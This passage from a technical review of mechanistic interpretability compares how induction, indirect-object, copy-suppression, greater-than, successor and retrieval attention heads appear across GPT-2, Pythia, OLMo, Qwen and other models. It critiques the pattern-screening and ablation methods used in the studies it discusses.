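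#### The same score at different sizes and stages of training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads as the seven Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

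These heads may replace simple copying with a more general method, or they may do both and score lower on induction because their attention spreads over more kinds of target. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first interpretation because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. Either way, screening heads halfway through training could label one as an induction head shortly before its main contribution changes.

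The strength of the pattern doesn't predict the size of the effect across models either. Yin and Steinhardt found broadly similar induction scores in small and large models, but removing the heads lowered few-shot accuracy less as models grew. Function-vector scores didn't follow the ablation results any better. They showed no clear trend with size and were very low in Llama 2 7B, one of the largest models in the study.

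## Indirect-object heads in GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Matching heads across models is harder for indirect object identification (IOI) than for induction, because several kinds of head perform IOI in sequence in GPT-2 small. A counterpart in another model has to perform the same step as well as attend to the same words. Four studies have looked for these heads progressively further from the original setting: on new prompts in GPT-2 small, in a larger GPT-2, in the Pythia family, and in OLMo and OLMoE.

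### The original circuit on new prompts

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as listing the names, removing the one that repeats and outputting the other. This procedure doesn't determine an output when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting a sentence such as "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt. In a harder version, they mentioned Mary a third time. They used 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives average logit differences, which are positive when the logit for Mary is higher than the logit for the other name.

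| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The whole model still favours Mary, though less strongly. Its average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for Mary over John on the original prompts, 8 to 1 when Mary is mentioned twice and 3 to 1 when she is mentioned three times. Oddly, the original circuit does better on the new prompts than the whole model.

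Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they tested the circuit, by replacing everything outside it with averages. The original circuit has a path into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because no other name repeated in Wang and colleagues' prompts. Averaging therefore removes the evidence that Mary repeats but keeps the evidence that John does, which reveals the answer. L8H6, an S-inhibition head, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

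They then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and no new ones. The circuit needed only ten extra connections for each repeated mention of Mary, on top of its original 110. These connections mostly work against the right answer, because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" too. With them included, the circuit's logit difference is 77% of the whole model's when the prompt mentions Mary twice and 79% when it mentions her three times.

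The evidence only partly explains how the model still picks the right name. With two mentions of Mary, the logit difference averages 2.83 when Mary comes first in the prompt and 1.20 when John does. L2H2, a previous-token head, gives about twice as much attention to whichever name comes first, which may explain some of this gap. The heads kept their roles on the new prompts, but the simple description of what they do together did not hold.

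### GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium has the same design as GPT-2 small but has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on this model with 1,000 prompts. On every prompt, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Several name-movers were among the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits. The heads that most affected the name-movers' queries were S-inhibition heads, which used information from induction and duplicate-token heads.

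The steps come in the same order as in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads are L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13 (listed as L13H14 in an appendix), and the name-movers follow in layers 14 to 19. Merullo and colleagues say that all the components of the original circuit are active, but the three rounds of patching they describe do not reach the previous-token heads, so the evidence for those heads is weaker. They used the TransformerLens detector to confirm the induction and duplicate-token heads only after patching had shown that these heads mattered.

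Negative name-movers work differently in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 small, they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which hurts performance. GPT-2 Medium has one active negative name-mover, L19H1, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". L19H1 has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head, but a search for heads that attend from the last word to "Mary" would miss it. Its queries also depend on a set of heads mostly separate from the S-inhibition heads, chiefly L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9.

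#### The 78% overlap

Merullo and colleagues also report a 78% overlap between the GPT-2 Medium circuits for two tasks, IOI and one in which the model must give the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt. Together the two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of these are in both. The three S-inhibition heads and L19H1 are only in the IOI circuit, and three heads that collect information about the question are only in the other one. There is no equivalent figure for the overlap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. Calculating one would require a rule for deciding which heads in the two models count as the same.

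The colour task was a good test of the S-inhibition heads because GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of its questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues forced the three heads to attend to the two wrong colours. If the heads do the same thing in this task as in IOI, this should make the name-movers attend less to the wrong colours. It did, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. Applying the intervention to L19H1 alone gave 78.1%, and applying it to all four heads gave 93.7%.

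The experimenters had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the result shows only what these heads can do with the right input. But it is better evidence of a causal role than a fall in accuracy after ablation, because it confirms a specific prediction about how one group of heads affects another.

### The Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They first used attribution to quickly estimate how much each connection between components matters. Attribution combines the change in a component's output between a normal prompt and a corrupted one with the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to that change. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so "John" is the right answer.

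For each model and checkpoint, they kept the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored only the heads in this set to follow the different kinds of head through training, so the analysis would usually leave out a head that attends to the right name but doesn't affect the answer.

#### Checking the algorithm

The next question was whether the heads do the same things in the same order as in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in three stages. At each stage, they computed the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected kinds:

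$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} |e_h|}{\sum_{h} |e_h|},$$

where $e_h$ is the change in logit difference from patching head $h$ along the path in question, and $C$ is the set of heads that pass the test for that stage.

| Effect measured on | Expected heads | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Name-movers and heads that lower a name's logit | Copy score or copy-suppression score above 10% |
| Name-movers | S-inhibition | Removing the position signal lowers the logit difference and shifts attention from "Mary" to "John" |
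| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token | Induction or duplicate-token score above average |

Pythia-70M never learned the task. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the effect on the logits. They stayed fairly level after the circuit formed.

The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 began to score as a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance did not drop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the name-movers from their analysis of this model as L8H2, L8H10, L9H4 and L10H7, without L4H6. The larger models' circuits include duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacks. Larger models also tend to use more components for the task, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size.

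These checks are good evidence that the same broad steps recur, but the 10% threshold is very loose compared with the original name-movers' copy scores, which are above 95%. The selection therefore depends mostly on the measured effect. Another reason to doubt that L4H6 is a name-mover is that induction heads also copy, and L4H6 ranks first in Pythia-160M for attention to the induction target.

A high share can also hide differences between models, because the first stage combines several kinds of head. Suppose name-movers account for 70% of the direct effect in one model and copy-suppression heads for 10%, while in another model the figures are reversed. Both models have a share of 80%, but removing the name-movers would affect them very differently. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt.

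### Copy suppression with the opposite effect

Copy-suppression heads act on words that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of "Mary", but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of "John". The researchers suggest that both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act, and that the heads respond to the name that occurs more often.

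Suppose a head lowers each name's logit by three times the attention it gives that name. With 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it lowers their logits by 1.8 and 0.3, which reduces the logit difference (Mary minus John) by 1.5. With the attention reversed, it raises the difference by 1.5, even though its OV circuit can be the same in both cases.

The score that identifies copy-suppression heads doesn't register this difference, because researchers compute it on ordinary web text. They remove everything a head does except lower the logits of words that it attends to and that the model is likely to predict. They then measure how far the model's predictions move from normal, $D_{\text{CS}}$, and compare this with the change from replacing the head's whole output with an average, $D_{\text{mean}}$:

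$$\text{copy-suppression score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

If these distances are 0.02 and 0.10, copy suppression accounts for 80% of what the head does. A head that makes the right name less likely in IOI would score just as high as one that makes the wrong name less likely.

L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium also lowers the logit of "John", so the reversal is not simply a difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. Not every such head in Pythia helps, either. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Pythia-160M also has a negative name-mover, L9H1, which attends where the name-movers do and lowers the logit of "Mary". Researchers therefore need to record which name's logit a head lowers as well as the head's type.

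A head that attends from the last word to "John" and lowers the logit of "John" can pass a pattern screen for S-inhibition heads even if it has no influence on the name-movers.

### Screening by pattern in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Xu started from attention patterns instead of effects. Xu used four screens to select candidate heads in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, then replaced those heads' outputs with their averages over 500 IOI prompts. The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for ten random draws of heads from the same layers in brackets.

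| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover, top five | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition, top five | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Xu concludes that the three models solve the same task in different ways, with Pythia relying mainly on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name-mover heads.

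However, the S-inhibition results for Pythia and OLMo are almost identical, and both are well outside the range of most random draws. The claim that these two models work differently therefore depends heavily on the previous-token result. Without it, S-inhibition candidates would have the largest effect in both models.

#### The previous-token result in Pythia

The 82-point fall is the largest effect in the table, but it has no ten-draw control. Xu says the ten draws cover every screen with an effect on accuracy and calls the advantage over random heads infinite, but the table of random draws has no previous-token row. The previous-token candidates are in layers 1 to 7, where an ablation can affect much of the later processing, and they outnumber the five heads in each IOI screen.

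Removing these heads could damage the model in general, although there is some evidence against this. The same ablation leaves Pythia's accuracy unchanged at 99.6% on a task that requires naming a year later than a given one. But many answers count as correct on that task, so a fairly damaged model might still do well. Better checks would be to measure loss on ordinary text and to ablate random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

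The result also doesn't fit the original circuit well. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute to IOI through induction heads. If Pythia used the same route, removing its induction heads should also badly hurt performance, but it lowers performance by only one point. The information might instead travel through weaker induction heads that the screen missed, or the previous-token heads might do something else that the task needs.

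The remaining accuracy is only about 8%, whereas choosing between the two names at random would give around 50%. Pythia must therefore either strongly favour "John" or, on many prompts, answer with something other than a name. The logit difference could help separate these possibilities, but Xu reports only accuracy for this ablation.

#### Removing two groups together in Pythia

Because removing Pythia's name-mover candidates does not hurt performance, Xu concludes that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that the name-movers only read it. This is doubtful because accuracy fell to 37.6% when Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together. The logit difference also fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so "John" had the higher logit on average.

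Removing ten heads in layers 8 to 13 reversed the preference, which should not have happened if the early layers had settled the answer. Removing "the entire late-layer set" improved accuracy, but Xu doesn't say which heads are in that set. It can hardly include all ten heads, unless removing other heads as well undoes the damage.

This may be because the name-movers have backups, as they do in GPT-2 small. When intact, the S-inhibition heads steer these backups towards "Mary", so removing five name-movers makes little difference. Without the S-inhibition heads, the backups have less guidance, and a simple tendency to copy names would favour "John", which occurs twice.

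The reversal is small, though. A logit difference of −0.47 gives odds of only 1.6 to 1 for "John", whereas reversing the S-inhibition signals in GPT-2 small moved the logit difference to −3.16. Pythia seems to have lost most of the information about which name to choose, with a slight bias left over. This ablation doesn't test Xu's description of the ten heads as a pathway that can drive the prediction by itself. Xu also reports no control in which ten random heads are ablated together.

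#### A smaller margin in OLMoE

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates reduces the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, while top-1 accuracy stays at about 59%. Xu proposes that the name-movers determine which word gets the highest logit, and the S-inhibition heads determine how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".

There is a simpler explanation. OLMoE's usual mistake is to rank a word that isn't a name above both names. Made-up logits show how two ablations could then give different results:

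| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.0 | "Mary" |
| Without heads that lower "John" | 14.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 1.0 | "Mary" |
| Without heads that raise "Mary" | 13.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 3.0 | "the" |

The first ablation brings "John" closer to "Mary" without changing the answer. After the second, "the" overtakes "Mary", although "Mary" is still well ahead of "John". One group of heads raises the right name and the other lowers the wrong one, so no separate component is needed to control the margin between the names.

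The positions of the heads also support this reading. Three of OLMoE's five S-inhibition candidates (L13H1, L13H2 and L13H5) are in layer 13, but all five name-mover candidates are in layers 9 to 12. A head can't change where an earlier head attends, so these three can't steer those name-movers. They might steer other name-movers in the last two layers, or they might lower the logit of "John" directly, as L19H1 does in GPT-2 Medium. Direct logit attribution would show which they do.

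Xu describes the S-inhibition heads in OLMo as lowering the logit of "John" and calls this the classical mechanism. But in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name-movers' queries. The screen can't distinguish these two roles, and Xu did no path patching to separate them.

The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that OLMoE still prefers "Mary" to "John" on every prompt, either. On about 41% of prompts, neither name was the intact model's top answer, so "John" could overtake "Mary" on those without affecting top-1 accuracy. The share of prompts on which "Mary" beats "John" would show whether this happened, but Xu reports it only for the intact model.

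Lower logits for words that aren't names might also explain the 26-point gain from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads.

#### The GPT-2 model that fails

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu, however, says that GPT-2 small can't do IOI and uses this as a reason to study models with a billion parameters. The model Xu lists as "GPT-2 124M" has a top-1 accuracy of 13% and prefers "Mary" to "John" on only 57% of prompts.

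Xu probably tested a model of GPT-2's size trained on different data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the earlier paper in the series, uses models trained on TinyStories, FineWeb, the Pile and DCLM. TinyStories goes with the 51-million-parameter model, the Pile with Pythia, and DCLM with OLMo and OLMoE, which leaves FineWeb, a collection of web text, for the 124-million-parameter model. That model's failure is therefore probably no evidence about the model in which Wang and colleagues found the circuit. Pythia-160M learns the task too, so IOI doesn't require a billion parameters.

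### Why one study finds consistency and the other doesn't

Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in every Pythia model that learned the task, while Xu found a different main cause in each of three models. The findings may differ because Tigges and colleagues studied a single model family and Xu compared several. The Pythia models share their training data and tokenizer, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to that family.

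But that can't be the whole explanation, because the studies seem to disagree about Pythia. Pythia 1B is within the size range that Tigges and colleagues examined, and they found that name-movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the logits, but in Xu's experiment, removing the name-mover candidates did no harm.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each study chose its heads. Suppose ten heads attend strongly to "Mary", but only two of them affect the answer. Path patching finds those two, and a copying test then labels both as name-movers. A pattern screen that keeps five of the ten could miss both, and would do so 22% of the time if the heads' attention scores were unrelated to their effects. A study using path patching would therefore report that name-movers produce the answer, while a study using the pattern screen might report that they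 don't.

The interventions can also give different results for the same heads. In GPT-2 small, path patching shows a large direct effect from the three name-movers, but ablating all three barely lowers the logit difference.

Xu nevertheless describes name-movers as the primary cause in GPT-2 small and contrasts this with Pythia. Under Xu's test, GPT-2 small's name-movers would probably not count as a primary cause, so the two models' results might look similar. Comparing circuits across models requires applying the same intervention and metric to all of them, including the model where the circuit was first found.

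Some of the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE may still be real. The name-mover candidates matter clearly more than random heads only in OLMoE, while the S-inhibition candidates affect accuracy in Pythia and OLMo but not in OLMoE. With only one training run of each model, the random seed could also explain these differences. Testing several sizes of each family would help separate the effect of size from that of family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) uses this kind of design, with IOI tests on three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models.

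Pythia 1B is the best model for resolving the disagreement, because the family and training run would be the same. Researchers could path-patch Xu's ten candidates and then ablate the heads that path patching identifies as important, using the same prompts and reporting both accuracy and logit difference. If the two sets of heads are mostly different, the pattern screen is selecting the wrong heads. If they are mostly the same, the disagreement comes from the interventions, and compensation by other heads is the most likely explanation.

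## Greater-than, successor, variable-binding and retrieval heads

Xu ran the same kind of test on three more tasks, again with Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each task has its own pattern screen, which measures attention from the last token of the prompt.

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Where a candidate head should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number from 33 to 99 | "32" |
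| Successor | Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday | Saturday | "Friday", the last token itself |
| Variable binding | Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Alice lives in | Paris | "Paris" |

For each task and model, Xu replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with their averages. The next table gives the resulting changes in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points. Bracketed figures are for random heads from the same layers. They show the mean and standard deviation of ten draws for the first two tasks, but only one figure per model for variable binding.

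| Task | Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | None (accuracy) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| | Five candidates | −68.6 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −0.6 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −4.6 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| | Previous-token | 0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Successor | None (accuracy) | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| | Five candidates | −38.1 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −80.5 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −1.7 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |
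| | Previous-token | −28.0 | – | −57.6 |
| Variable binding | None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| | Five candidates | +37.4 (−7.6) | −26.6 (+6.0) | −9.2 (about −6) |
| | Previous-token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

### Greater-than

The screen works best on greater-than in Pythia. Removing the five candidate heads cuts accuracy to 31%, while removing random heads from the same layers has no effect. Guessing two-digit numbers at random would be right about 54% of the time, so Pythia does worse than chance without these heads. It may often repeat the starting year, for example, or give something other than a year.

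The five heads share little except where they attend on this prompt. On the synthetic induction test, L7H0 is an induction head, L4H1 is a strong attention sink, two others are weak sinks, and the fifth fits no class. Pythia's strongest induction head, L4H4, is not among them. Xu attributes its absence to the fact that L4H4 attends to the token after a repeated token, whereas the target here is the decade of the first year. But on this prompt both descriptions refer to the same token, because "17" occurs twice and "32" follows its first occurrence. The greater-than screen is therefore an induction screen on ordinary words, and it ranks the heads differently from the screen on random tokens. Removing the heads that passed the random-token screen, including L7H0, lowers the greater-than score by less than one point.

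In OLMo, removing the candidate heads hardly affects accuracy but lowers the margin between years after the starting year and years before it from about 5.0 to 3.0 logits. Xu interprets this as evidence that larger models implement some abilities as a bias on the whole output, so losing the main heads weakens the answer without changing it. A simpler explanation is that the scoring rule is easy to satisfy. The starting years end in 02 to 88, so a model that always answered "89" would get every prompt right. Accuracy can therefore stay near 100% even if a model has lost much of the information about when the war started.

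The screen also does little in OLMoE, where removing the previous-token heads costs slightly more accuracy than removing the candidates.

### Successor sequences

The 118 successor prompts include seven with days, 12 with months, five with ordinals and 94 with the numbers 1 to 99, because longer lists supply more prompts. About 80% of the score therefore measures counting, and a head that handled only days and months could lose its function with little effect on the score.

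The screen for successor heads picks heads that attend to the current token, since a successor head reads an item and writes the next one. But many heads attend to the current token without writing the next item. In OLMo, all five candidates are in layer 0, where removing random heads causes most of the same damage. Gould and colleagues' weight test would have been a better screen. It feeds each head the output of the first MLP. Layer-0 heads run before that MLP, so the test would have excluded all five.

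Pythia's top candidate, L3H5, attends almost entirely to the previous token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a previous-token selectivity for it far above the cut-off of 100, so the two ablations that hurt Pythia's performance on this task, by 38.1 and 28.0 points, probably both remove it. Xu interprets the two results as evidence of a mixed mechanism, but the loss of L3H5 could account for much of both drops. Ablating L3H5 alone would show how much of each drop comes from losing that head.

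The control for Pythia is too variable to support either reading. The ten random sets changed accuracy by between −73 and +1 points, so at least one did almost twice as much damage as the candidates. The random heads come from the same layers as Pythia's candidates (1, 2, 3, 7 and 8), so Xu's explanation for such swings, that removing almost any heads in layer 0 is destructive, doesn't apply. Some random sets may have included other heads that the task depends on. Listing each set's heads alongside its effect would help to find them.

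In OLMoE, removing the candidates does less damage than removing random heads, while removing the previous-token heads costs 57.6 points.

### Variable binding and harmful matches

Matching by pattern can find heads that make the model worse at variable binding. The five best candidates in Pythia are L7H2, L8H5, L8H7, L12H1 and L13H1. Removing all five raises accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one alone raises it by 13 to 23 points.

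Part of the gain could come from prompts on which Pythia had ranked a word that isn't a city first. Before the ablation, the right city had a higher logit than the wrong one on 73.2% of prompts, including about 24% of all prompts on which some other word had a higher logit than both. Even if the ablation fixed all of those, at least 13 of the 37 points would have to come from prompts on which Pythia had ranked the wrong city above the right one, so the heads also interfere with the choice between the cities.

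Xu's explanation is that four of the five heads are mainly attention sinks, and that removing them stops a signal from the first token that competes with the answer. This doesn't fit well with mean ablation, which keeps the constant part of a head's output, and that part is most of what a head attending to the first token would contribute. The heads also don't attend much to the first token on these prompts. They put 30% to 40% of their attention on the right city and 20% to 34% on the wrong one, which leaves at most half for everything else.

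Another possibility is that they lower the logits of the cities they attend to, as copy-suppression heads do. Since they attend somewhat more to the right city, they would lower its logit more. Removing them would then raise both accuracy and the logit difference, and the logit difference did rise, from 0.39 to 1.43. One of the five, L13H1, is also Pythia's top name-mover candidate in IOI, where removing the name-mover candidates raised accuracy too. Direct logit attribution would show whether these heads raise or lower the cities' logits.

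The same head can be a candidate for several tasks, and removing it can affect them differently. In Pythia, L8H5 is a candidate for greater-than, successor and variable binding. Removing it with four other heads ruins performance on greater-than, but removing it alone improves performance on variable binding.

#### Leaving out the attention sinks

Xu then repeated the search, excluding heads whose best class was first-token. In Pythia, the search selected L7H2, L4H4, L13H3, L7H0 and L0H2, and removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, to 32.8%. Xu concludes that the filter recovered the real circuit.

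That conclusion goes too far, although the filtered set is better than the first one. L7H2 is in both sets, and removing it alone improves accuracy by at least 13 points. L4H4 and L7H0 belong to the ordinary induction set, and removing that set lowers accuracy by 13.8 points without any filtering. The new set also has no random control, and some of its heads come from different layers.

Applying the filter to OLMo removes the heads that do the work. All five of OLMo's original candidates are first-token heads, and their individual effects differ:

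| Head removed from OLMo 1B | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| L14H15 | −17 |
| L12H8 | −10 |
| L13H1 | −6 |
| L2H7 | +0.4 |
| L12H9 | +13 |

Removing all five heads lowers accuracy by 26.6 points, while removing the five best heads that pass the filter lowers it by only 0.8. Most of OLMo's heads are first-token heads, so a filter that excludes them leaves less than a quarter of the model to search. The filter doesn't help in OLMoE either, where removing the heads it selects raises accuracy by 3 points.

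Xu advises ablating every candidate separately instead of filtering in advance. That is sensible, because a head's label describes where it attends on one kind of input, and a head that attends mostly to the first token on that input may attend to a city in the task prompts. Measuring attention to the first token on the task prompts is also worthwhile, and would have shown that Pythia's supposed sinks mostly attended to other tokens.

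Xu introduced this filter after the first set of candidate heads turned out to be harmful, and judged it by whether the new set was helpful. With enough possible filters, one will probably select some heads that the task depends on. A filter chosen this way needs testing on new prompts, against random sets drawn from the heads that pass it.

Well-chosen screens can also select harmful heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides heads that share the function-vector label into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. The experiments identified both groups on one family of rules and ablated them on another. In the 410-million-parameter model, with the rule families in one order, removing the writers lowered the score for the right label by 0.258 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.327. Removing the whole function-vector group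 changed the score by +0.062, with a confidence interval that included zero, so this ablation alone would have made the heads look irrelevant.

Unlike L8H5, the writers and cancellers kept the direction of their effect when the task changed. This held in all six comparisons, which covered three model sizes and both orders of the rule families. But both families used the same prompt format and two answer labels, so the change in task was smaller than going from years to cities.

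### Previous-token heads in OLMoE

In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowers accuracy more than removing the task's own candidates on all three of these tasks, but not on IOI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through eight of the 64 MLPs in a layer. Xu proposes that such models rely on previous-token heads to move information between positions and build other abilities on top of them, perhaps because each token uses only part of the network.

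The large effects in the successor and variable-binding results give some support for this. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain them, because removing the same heads improves IOI and lowers the greater-than score by only six points. But the previous-token set has eight heads, while the task sets have five. Xu says that the previous-token ablation has a clean random control, but gives no figures for a random control on these tasks.

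The comparison also depends on how good the task screens are. If a screen finds the wrong heads, the previous-token heads rank first by default. This probably happened on successor sequences, where OLMoE's candidates mattered less than random heads. A screen that found the right heads might have changed the ranking.

OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, also does worse on variable binding without its previous-token heads than without its candidate heads. The task itself may explain this. "Lives in" occurs after both names, so at the final "in" the model needs information about whose city to retrieve, and previous-token heads could help pass that information along. The best test would be to train two models on the same data, one with experts and one without, using several seeds for each. Xu suggests testing other mixture-of-experts models first.

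### Retrieval heads

Retrieval tasks use much longer prompts. A model might receive a company's annual report followed by "In which state is the company incorporated?" Retrieval heads attend from the question or the answer to the passage that contains the fact. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* reports that they make up less than 5% of attention heads, and calls them universal because every long-context model it examined has them. This does not establish whether the heads that matter for a given task in one model have counterparts that matter for it in another.

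*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, an ICML 2026 paper by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, addresses that question using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight tasks that involve extracting facts from SEC 10-K filings, the annual reports of US companies. For each task and model, they ranked the retrieval heads, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

Within each model, removing the heads found for one task generally hurt the other tasks too. If the models corresponded, the relative damage from removing each task's heads would be similar across models. For example, if removing the heads found for company addresses did more damage than removing those found for auditors' names in one model, the same should be true in another. After allowing for the number of heads removed, the damage in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another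 ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15), depending on the pair of models.

The tasks that failed after an ablation were more consistent across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models use different populations of heads to extract facts but are vulnerable on similar tasks.

The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. If a model uses much the same pool of heads for all eight tasks, as the results within each model suggest, ablating any task's group will do similar damage. The remaining differences between groups would be small and noisy, so they would correlate weakly between models even if the pools corresponded well. Also, with only eight independent points, an $R^2$ below about 0.5 could easily be chance, and the extra points from ablating different numbers of heads come from the same eight tasks. The shared vulnerability may also have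 a simple cause, since the hardest tasks would probably fail first in any model.

The ablated heads seem to carry the answer. Restoring their normal outputs recovered from a substantial part to nearly all of the log-probability that the ablation had removed. Restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not. This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter in each model, but the ranking doesn't match heads between models. A ranking by attention couldn't do that because it ignores the heads' outputs, as Gema and colleagues point out.

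The ablations may have carried over so well within each model because all eight tasks ask for a fact from the same kind of document. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) gave every head a retrieval score on each of a more varied set of tasks and measured the cosine similarity between the tasks' lists of scores. Most tasks with real text had a similarity above 0.66 to artificial versions of themselves. Question answering was much less similar to a summarisation task, in which some heads attended to the number of the document to cite and others to the text of the insight. A set of retrieval heads found on one task may therefore be incomplete for another, even in the same model.

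Head numbers are usually arbitrary, but that study could use them to match heads, even when the models had been fine-tuned on different data. This works because fine-tuned copies of one model start with the same heads in the same places.

### Comparing numbers in six models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper at the ACL student research workshop, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used a different greater-than task. A typical prompt is "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and the correct reply is "No". They chose this format to avoid the induction-like behaviour that the prompt about the war can trigger. All six models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, scored at least 98%.

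They looked for heads by patching, without using attention patterns. They swapped the two numbers in the prompt to reverse the correct answer. They then inserted one head's output from the original prompt into the run on the swapped prompt and measured the fraction of the original logit difference this restored, where 1 means all of it.

| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
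| Qwen3-1.7B | L17H1, 0.32 | L17H11, 0.28 | L15H9, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L24H5, 0.37 | L24H7, 0.20 | L24H0, 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | L22H5, 0.33 | L23H0, 0.17 | L27H8, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L18H15, 0.22 | L20H1, 0.13 | L18H4, 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | L15H4, 0.23 | L13H21, 0.09 | L31H3, 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L25H8, 0.08 | L38H14, 0.07 | L31H3, 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit concentrated in a few heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the work over many. The strongest heads in the Qwen models do sit at similar depths, 61% to 67% of the way through the model. But by these scores, Llama's top head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's, scoring 2.6 times as high as the next head compared with 1.7 times, and only Gemma has no clear top head.

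Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along its first two principal components, the directions along which it varies most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" separated only after the layer with the strongest head, which suggests that this head creates the signal. In Llama they separated two layers before that layer, and in Gemma about seven layers before, so the strongest heads in those models may only pass the signal on.

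However, a signal can be present in the residual stream without showing up in the two leading directions, and the results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that this happens. In path patching, L20H12 influenced both of the model's main heads in layer 24, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10. So something that distinguishes the two answers must reach layer 24, although the plot shows no separation there. A classifier trained to tell the two answers apart at each layer would be a better test.

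The similarity within the Qwen family is also weaker than Bhardia and colleagues claim when they say that the structure is consistent in all four models. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, one earlier head influences both main heads, but in the other two models, no connection between heads scores above 0.07. For Qwen3-4B, the listed connections involve L22H6, although patching had identified L22H5.

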